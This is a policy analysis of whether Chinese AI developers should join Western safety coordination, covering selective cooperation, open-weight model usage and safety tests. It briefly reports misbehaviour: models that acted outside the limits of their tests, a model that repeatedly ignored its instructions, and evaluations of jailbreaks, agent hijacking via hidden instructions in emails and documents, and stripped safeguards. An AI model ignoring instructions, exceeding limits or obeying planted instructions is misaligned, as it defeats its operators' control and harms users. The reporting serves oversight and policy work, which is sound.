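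Chinese and Western developers already have a good deal of contact, so formal membership would also add less than you might expect. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Concordia's Tse both sit on its steering committee. No one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu is listed as a contributor, so even a forum open to Chinese companies can miss some of the most important ones.

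Membership would be most likely to change a developer's conduct where safety also serves the developer's interests, as with sandboxes. There is much less reason to expect a Chinese company to give up sales because its foreign peers disapprove.

### Rival institutions

Advocates of inclusion also fear that exclusion will split AI governance into two systems, with different tests and different definitions of safety. Developers could then choose the easier system. China is building institutions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe an ambition to create an alternative structure in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and model-testing capacity.

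Exclusion from safety bodies probably did not cause much of this. The members of the new world organisation are states, and China is offering them a share in AI more than a safety regime. That offer appeals to governments. Tanner and colleagues note that when the UN consulted widely before its July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. China would have had the same reasons to court those governments even if Alibaba had been a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese officials deny that they are building a rival. They call the organisation a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

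The split is also incomplete. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. The leaked State Department letter warned partners against such double membership.

The fear that exclusion will push Chinese developers away is more plausible in the narrower area of technical standards, where it could well come true. A company that had no part in designing a test has little reason to adopt it, especially when a Chinese institute offers another one.

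### What contact reveals

Chu argued that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that a country that stops talking cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

Washington has a good substitute for contact with Chinese developers when it wants to assess capabilities, since American testers can examine open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 themselves. Through contact, they would also learn things they cannot get from the weights, such as which dangers a developer tested for, what nearly went wrong, what it has not yet released, and which officials in Beijing would deal with an emergency. In an interview in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, defends sustained dialogue partly because both sides worry about AI-enabled cyber and biological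 attacks.

How much participants learn from talks depends on who attends. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks, and government officials are unlikely to know in detail how a company trains its models. Engineers from DeepSeek would know more, but they would also learn from their American counterparts.

Chu's reason for talking also conflicts with the scientists' reason. A developer will describe an accident frankly if it expects help preventing the next one, but will say as little as possible if it thinks the other side is looking for weaknesses to exploit. So a group that served American intelligence well would probably be bad at improving Chinese safety practice.

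### Beijing's diplomatic gain

Critics can object that Beijing gains from talks whatever they achieve. In Roytburg's account of the September summit, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control, in nearly the same words that speakers had used at the UN Security Council the day before. Trump had posted that morning, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The contrast let Beijing look like the responsible party, though no Chinese developer had to give anything up.

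The two governments then agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. By October they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible announcement for their leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Leaders who need something to announce may settle for an agreement with little substance. The German Marshall Fund, which favours talks, concedes that recent ones have produced little except frustration.

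Supporters of talks can reply that Beijing can make this gain without American participation. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing in Shanghai even though the United States did not take part. Xi had promoted the new organisation at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting. Its absence probably helped him more than sending a negotiator would have.

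The prestige China gains from taking part does not by itself make anyone less safe. It does harm if Washington loosens chip controls in exchange for a ceremony, or accepts a vague statement when it could have had a useful agreement. The remedy is to ask for something specific. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

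The reply is convincing as far as governments are concerned. A working group of engineers would be better, since it could meet in private and would give Beijing very little to publicize. But such a group might not be possible without an official dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that an official dialogue matters because the Chinese side needs a "green light from the top", and Chinese companies may well wait for that approval before they join anything.

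## The case for cooperating subject by subject

A third group of researchers and officials would decide separately about each subject on which developers and governments might share information. People arguing about whether to admit Chinese developers often treat cooperation as all or nothing instead. The third group might help Alibaba's engineers define an AI incident, for example, but would not teach them how to get the most out of a model in a test of hacking skill.

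The American government has begun to do something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the new dialogue with China would share methods of testing models and create a channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to slowing development. At the October event at Brookings, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", China Daily reported. The two sides would start with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time.

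If the value of sharing several subjects with Chinese developers is the sum of each subject's benefit minus its harm, then sharing only the subjects whose benefit exceeds their harm is worth at least as much as sharing everything or sharing nothing. For example, if a common definition of an incident is worth +3, shared testing software +1, and methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities −5, then sharing all three is worth −1, sharing none is worth 0, and sharing only the definition and the software is worth +4.

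Cooperating subject by subject assumes that somebody can tell which subjects are suitable, and that cooperating on one does not change the value of cooperating on another. Defenders of exclusion doubt that a coordination body could seal off its sensitive subjects. Advocates of inclusion can argue that some benefits, such as trust, come only with full membership.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

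The main attempt to sort the subjects is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). The paper, whose 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes four risks.

Joint safety research can make the world's best models more capable, as training from human feedback did. A country has reason to hold back from such research if it wants those gains for itself or would prefer that nobody have them.

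Cooperation can also help Chinese developers catch up. American engineers who explain a method they already use bring Chinese developers closer to the frontier without advancing the frontier itself.

Some projects would expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works, and few governments would tell a rival.

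Cooperation can also give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software or using shared computers for other purposes.

Backdoors and leaks of sensitive information need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. A project can make backdoors less likely by publishing its code and paying outsiders to find flaws, but publishing sensitive information would spread it further.

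### Why verification and protocols look safer

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of work against these risks. Verification is research into how to confirm claims about AI, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and shared definitions, including safety frameworks. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

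| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

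Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because writing them mostly means agreeing on how to word what all the parties already know. Verification is nearly as safe because it only checks a claim that has already been made. For example, checking a developer's claim that it used a particular dataset reveals only whether the claim is true, whereas finding out what data it used would reveal a lot about its model.

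The parties can also limit in advance what an inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre might still see its security systems, and a country that helped design the checking equipment might build in a way to fake compliance.

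Infrastructure is a worse subject for cooperation because a computer that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing evaluation methods is difficult because it can reveal elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a model to perform at its best so that they don't underestimate it. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Anyone who learns such a technique from a tester can use it to improve a product.

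These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements of what rivals gained from earlier projects, and the authors all work at European or North American institutions. A Chinese panel might well consider verification riskier, since inspectors learn most about the side that has disclosed least.

No rating is higher than moderate, so the table is more useful for ranking areas than for ruling any out, and the paper says that rivals need not avoid infrastructure or evaluations. The areas are also so broad that tests for biased text, which require no secrets, share a row with tests of hacking skill. A more serious limit is that the paper leaves benefits for later research, giving rough values for c in the arithmetic above but none for b. A subject could be safe to share and still offer too little benefit to justify the expense of cooperating.

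### What the two countries already agree on

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for areas of agreement between the two countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently.

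The overlap was strong on making systems reliable, telling users how they work, using AI to improve safety, and consulting widely. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, liability and risk assessments.

Agreement that tests are necessary can hide a difference over what to test. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead addressed how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does.

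The American evidence is dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the study relies heavily on the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Washington still seems interested in testing. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But one speech is much weaker evidence than a set of regulations.

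Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the subjects on which countries agree may not be those where talks would do the most good. Two governments may agree about reliability because neither has to give anything up. Both papers favour work on shared standards, but Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of each, so they are not independent sources.

### The nuclear locks that America shared

The best-known precedent for selective sharing is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It wanted the locks for its own weapons partly because it had placed some with NATO forces in Europe and, according to the National Security Archive, feared that an ally might seize one or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. *National Security Action Memorandum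 No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before. The lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

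The Soviet Union did not have to join a group to get the lock design, and the United States could keep guarding its other nuclear secrets. The locks are therefore a good precedent for cooperating on selected subjects, but they offer little support for admitting a rival as a member of a group.

AI safety methods are harder to separate from the systems they make safe. A lock on a bomb does not make it more powerful, but a test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack, as RAND points out. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. RAND therefore favors discussing risk-management procedures and incident reporting rather than technical matters. Bucknall and colleagues think that technical research on verification is fairly safe too.

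American policymakers also feared that the locks would give Pakistan firmer control over its nuclear weapons and so lead it to keep them at higher readiness. More dependable AI might likewise encourage the Chinese military to use it in riskier settings. Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues trace what the Soviet Union did with the lock design, so the precedent is better evidence that rivals can share a safety device than that sharing one makes the world safer.

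Americans have also cooperated selectively with China itself. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on topics such as security against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the non-profit NTI (2026). Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. So an obvious common interest did not protect official work from the wider rivalry, but personal contacts between experts continued.

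### Dividing up a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Some parts of a test can be much more sensitive than others. Suppose American and Chinese developers want a shared test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Chinese and foreign developers would first have to agree on what to measure, since their governments have approached biological risk so differently. They might choose uplift, which is the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task with the model's help minus the share who complete it with only a search engine. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. A study would need nearly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, so the agreement should cover sample sizes as well as the uplift that would delay a release. Developers could agree on these protocols without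 revealing how to make a pathogen.

Software that puts questions to a model and records its answers is also fairly safe to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI) already do this, and Bucknall and colleagues think such general tools probably expose nothing sensitive.

The dangerous questions and their answers should stay private. They contain specialist knowledge and would show which steps experts consider hardest. A developer could also train a model on them, and somebody who wanted a model with dangerous abilities could use the scores to measure progress. New elicitation methods should stay private too, because they can directly improve a model's performance.

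Each side could write its own secret questions to the common specification. The two sides could then run both tests on the same ten open-weight models and compare the rankings to check whether the tests measured the same thing. If the rankings were similar, an American developer could interpret a Chinese score without seeing the Chinese questions.

Joint testing would go further but require more trust. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes of secure environments that keep test data private. Ideally, one party would supply the model and the other the questions, and the environment would release only the score. Both would have to trust whoever built the environment, which again raises the risk of a backdoor.

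American testers can already test a Chinese open-weight model with secret questions, but only after its release. The main advantage of a shared test is that the developer could run it before release, when the result could still change the decision.

### Membership in grades

A body that decided what to share subject by subject would need more than one kind of member. Siddiqui and colleagues propose something similar, assigning subjects to different forums. Governments would discuss national-security tests and how to keep model weights away from criminals and other non-state groups. Standards organisations would deal with reliability and robustness, but only in commercial products. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing the origin of digital content, would either admit Chinese companies to its discussions or open a separate track for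 them.

The Frontier Model Forum could make similar distinctions among its members. Any developer that met published conditions might help write incident definitions and testing procedures. A developer that had also kept its commitments for, say, two years might receive warnings about criminal misuse. Only a small inner group would see working methods for bypassing safeguards, private test questions and details of how companies protect their model weights.

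Membership grades would partly solve the problem of using membership to reward companies that can never escape Chinese law. A well-behaved firm could rise to the highest grade at which little harm would follow if the Chinese state read its notes. If no Chinese firm can ever join the inner group, the rules should make that explicit, because holding out a promotion that never comes would cause more resentment than stating the limit openly.

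The arrangement would also create a good deal of work, because someone would have to assign each document a grade and review that grade as circumstances changed. A flaw that is too dangerous to mention may be harmless within days, once every developer has fixed it.

### Whether sensitive subjects would stay separate

Defenders of exclusion can object that engineers' conversations don't stay within agreed subjects. Someone explaining a general standard for protecting model weights may reveal how their own company protects them. Negotiators who want progress will also keep pressing to add subjects. Chan recommends starting small and building up, which is what defenders of exclusion would fear.

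Standards themselves can also be misused. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have used a World Trade Organization agreement, which requires countries to use international standards, as a pretext for imposing on foreign companies in China standards that the Chinese actors had largely pushed through themselves. They consider such misuse the exception, but it shows that protocols can do harm even when they contain no secrets.

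A coordinating body could prevent most accidental disclosures by exchanging only written documents that its members had cleared beforehand. Members would then lose the personal contact that RAND thinks may be important for later cooperation. Firms could still use standards to gain an advantage, so the body would need to keep the right to reject bad standards.

How much a leak would matter depends partly on what Chinese developers already obtain through theft and copying. They would also discover many things themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' delay could be important if AI progress became much faster.

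### Whether the safe subjects are worth sharing

Advocates of inclusion have the opposite complaint, that cooperating on these subjects may change little. Protocols are safe largely because nobody learns anything new from them, so a developer may not change what it does. Verification is useful mainly when there is an agreement to verify. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable model for AI at this stage. He told the Brookings event that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

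Supporters of selective cooperation can reply that protocols are useful even when nobody learns anything from them. Two companies that run the same test can compare results, and each can see whether the other has skipped it. Verification research may also take years, so governments that wait for an agreement before starting it could have no way to enforce the agreement.

Beijing wants an equal say in the rules, so it might still refuse junior membership in a group of American companies. In September it agreed with Washington on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported, so it will accept narrow arrangements between equals. The separate tracks that Siddiqui and colleagues suggest for industry groups might be easier for it to accept than junior membership.

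The complaint is also less damaging if the body judges particular projects instead of whole areas. Sandboxes, for example, are among the problems that Matt Sheehan said technical exchanges could help with. A better sandbox does not make a model more intelligent, so sharing one would probably do little to advance the frontier or improve a rival's position. Describing a company's own sandbox could help an attacker, but the members could design a new one in the open and invite outsiders to look for backdoors. A shared sandbox would still make dangerous experiments easier to run, which is RAND's worry about safety technology in general. Even so, after a summer in which both American and Chinese models acted outside the limits of their tests, sandboxes seem a better candidate for sharing than the moderate ratings for infrastructure would suggest.

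## Influence over Chinese open-weight models

An agreement that safety bodies reach without Chinese developers may also not cover everyone who uses those developers' models. The number of users depends on what you count. Most published figures cover only open-weight models, so they leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose weights are private.

### How widely people use Chinese models

By March 2026, the Chinese open models tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) had 1.15 billion downloads, or 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about four fifths of the Chinese total. The report covers about 1,500 text-generating models released after ChatGPT and assigns each to the country where its developer has its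 headquarters. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, supplied monthly download figures up to July 2025, after which Lambert and Brand collected the totals daily.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivative models with more than five downloads. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. To measure use, they obtained monthly token counts from OpenRouter for its ten most-used open models. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

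Other counts give a lower share. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, gives the American share as 36.5%. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found a Chinese share of just over 45% when they counted only recently uploaded models, each for up to a year after its release. The ATOM figure is probably higher because Lambert and Brand left out image generators, search tools and other models that don't write text. All national shares are inexact because individuals and groups with no clear home country made the models behind about half of all downloads to date, and many of those models are adaptations of other people's.

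Qwen has continued to grow since the spring. In an August analysis, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. According to Constellation Research, the analysis also found about 200 new ones a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that American developers based most of their releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

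The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in more than two years. The larger figure probably covers many more kinds of model, so the two can't be compared directly.

Only one of these studies compares open models with closed ones. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one only for help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The most revealing are those that used a single family of models, because their authors had to choose one. In 2026, 44% of these papers used OpenAI's GPT, 22% used Qwen and 3% used DeepSeek. All the Chinese open-weight families together accounted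 for about 27%.

Much of that use is in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37% of 2026 papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. The difference is less certain than the overall figures because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen.

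Scientists' use of AI suggests that a coalition without Chinese developers fails to reach perhaps a tenth of AI use outside China, but more than half of the use of open models. However, scientists are not typical users, and published papers lag behind current practice by months.

### Why download counts mislead

A download is any request for a model's files. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers, while a programmer's automated test can download the same model every night without serving any. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, also by Lambert, calls the measure "very noisy". In an extreme case reported by The AI Wire, a small model that helps search engines compare texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is more than all the Chinese models in the ATOM count had received since 2023.

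Models with under 1 billion parameters also account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for only 1%, according to The AI Wire. The small models can sort documents or power search, but they can't plan an attack on a company's network. The models that do well on hacking tests are much larger. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, has 320 billion parameters. Download totals therefore provide almost no information about the models that worry governments most.

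Chinese developers also lead among large models, but the leading developers are different. In May 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, eight of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters were Chinese, and those eight accounted for about four fifths of the ten models' downloads. DeepSeek made five of the ten, and Qwen ranked last. Popularity among large models can change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January, with no comparable rise in downloads.

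### Which measure suits which risk

Some risks grow with ordinary use. If a model tends to write insecure code, the harm depends on how much code people ask it for, so the number of tokens it handles is the best measure. The number of models built from it matters more if they could inherit the flaw.

Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker needs only one copy. The risk therefore depends on how capable the best freely available model is, however few people have downloaded it. For example, CAISI noted that a month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. Fewer downloads mean that a flaw in the model would probably harm fewer ordinary users, but an attacker can still download it.

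A coalition could do a lot about flaws in everyday use by recruiting Alibaba alone, because Alibaba makes the models behind four fifths of downloads of Chinese models. To prevent misuse, the coalition would need nearly every developer of strong open-weight models, because attackers can use the model of any developer that stays out.

### How Chinese models do in safety tests

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, it compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's behind on performance and cost. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material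 that an AI agent reads. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of them hijacked the model. Software that kept inventing new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

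GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, where CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

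CAISI's comparison favours the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with all their makers' safeguards on, including the separate filters that screen requests, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service. Running the weights directly is a sensible way to test what someone who downloads the model will get, but a poor way to judge how careful Z.ai is. The biology test measured how readily the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

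British testers also found little to stop misuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a program works from its compiled code, but it complied when the testers asked again a few times. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

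Later models are more capable. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed one of these simulated attacks from beginning to end in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models on general release did so in six and seven. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions.

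Chinese testers have found problems too, which makes these findings harder to dismiss on the grounds that most of the testers work for governments that compete with China. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Only four were in its two safest categories and nine were "medium risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy anonymises most of its results, so the public cannot tell which models to avoid.

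Developers publish very little of their own testing. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. In an October 2026 article on Chinese developers' attitude to safety, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Some developers may test their models without publishing the results, but their users can't know whether they did.

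### What a developer can do before release

A developer has the most control during training. It can leave dangerous material out of the data, such as papers on making a virus more contagious. A model that was never trained on the material can't reveal it, even after someone removes its safeguards. Someone with the papers and enough computing power could still train the model on them, but that takes more skill than asking it a question. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives much weaker protection, since people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

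Outsiders usually can't tell whether a Chinese developer filtered its training data. NVIDIA, which hosts GLM-5.2, lists the size and collection method of the model's training data as "undisclosed". Members of a coalition could ask one another about filtering in confidence and share lists of topics to leave out. Such a list is fairly safe to share if it names subjects rather than particular papers. Membership could make a real difference because testing a finished model or setting rules for hosting it can't add filtering to training that has already happened.

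After training, the developer can test the model and decide whether to release the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the two weeks on safety tests with vetted security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

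Z.ai did this without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, so a Chinese developer does not need to be a member to delay a release. Z.ai may have followed the example of Anthropic, which had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners four months earlier. It also had a commercial motive, because calling a model too dangerous to release immediately advertises how capable it is.

However, two weeks is a short time, and part of the protection ended when it was over. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave those systems out. Irregular's results came two months after the announcement, by which time anyone could download the model.

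If a coalition had persuaded Moonshot to keep Kimi K3's weights private, attackers would have waited about a month longer for a model of similar ability. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's about a month later. The delay would have been longer if Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also agreed to withhold their weights, but any capable developer outside the agreement could have ended it by publishing its own.

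Chinese developers also have strong reasons to keep publishing weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. A company that stopped publishing would give up that advantage to its rivals. So membership seems more likely to lead to better tests and short delays than to a decision to keep the weights private for good.

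Withholding weights also harms defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face this year, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to The AI Wire. A coalition that discouraged all capable open-weight models would have taken that option away.

### What happens after release

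Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and some users publish versions with the safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each an average of 2.4 times. Copies stay available elsewhere even after Hugging Face or an uploader deletes the original.

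Of all the models and copies that 10a Labs found, 38% came from Chinese models and 57% from Western ones. The Chinese share of new ones rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability rather than to any preference for Chinese models. Chinese models were the base for a larger share of new derivatives in general, though Lambert and Brand count derivatives differently.

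Meta and Google both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but their membership has done little to prevent people from stripping the safeguards from their models. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma account for 69% of the Western-derived models whose origin 10a Labs could identify, or close to 40% of the whole collection, which is about as much as all the Chinese models combined. If Alibaba joined, other people could still strip the safeguards from Qwen. The Forum could influence only what Alibaba put into the model and whether it published the weights.

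### Influence without membership

Western companies and governments control many of the channels through which Chinese developers' models reach users abroad. They could use that control without including any Chinese developer in safety coordination.

Hugging Face, an American company, could require a safety report before it lists any new model above a certain size. The rule would affect very few uploads but cover most of the models with dangerous capabilities. A developer that refused could publish elsewhere, for example on Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, but would find fewer users outside China. Deleting a model after release would achieve much less because users would already have copies.

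Cloud providers probably have more influence. The largest models need expensive servers, so most users rent access from a company that runs the model. That company can filter requests, keep records and ban abusive customers, which restores much of the control that the developer gave up. Among American firms, NVIDIA already hosts GLM-5.2, and in June Microsoft was considering offering Chinese models on its platforms, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

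Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud providers, are all members of the Frontier Model Forum. They could agree on common safeguards for every Chinese model they host without needing the developers' consent. This would protect ordinary customers and stop careless criminals, but it would not stop an attacker who ran the model on private servers or used a provider without such safeguards.

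Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them, according to NIST. Few agencies are likely to buy directly from a Chinese developer, but an American supplier may have built its product on a Chinese model, as the software company Cursor did with its Composer model, according to Interconnects. A purchasing rule could require suppliers to name the model they built on and report its safety test results. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to do well on those tests only if private customers started asking for the same results.

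Such a rule would also show where Chinese models are being used, which download counts cannot. Stanford HAI, a research institute, urges policymakers to base decisions on that kind of detailed knowledge.

Chinese developers can also adopt published tests without permission. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI used it on GLM-5.2 in July and noted that Z.ai had not published any hacking test results. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another public test, CyberGym. CAISI's report may have influenced this decision, but high scores also help sell a model. Z.ai would have had much less reason to publish results from a test of how easily people can misuse the model.

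Hosting rules, purchasing rules and public tests give developers reasons to be more careful, but they don't let outsiders examine a model before its weights are public. A coalition could arrange early access with a willing Chinese developer without offering full membership. Z.ai already lets selected security firms test a model before release, and CAISI or UK AISI could ask for the same access.

Beijing could go further and require such tests by law. Its AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biology in September, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought tighter rules on open-weight releases might be close. Such rules would bind every developer in China, which no voluntary body could do. Z.ai and Moonshot would also no longer have to worry that a Chinese rival would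 release first.

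## Common standards and the standing of state-linked firms

Unless Beijing makes safety testing compulsory, a shared standard depends on Chinese developers keeping promises that nobody can enforce. One Chinese company signed an international set of such commitments in May 2024, and 17 signed a domestic set that December.

### What companies promised in Seoul and in China

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

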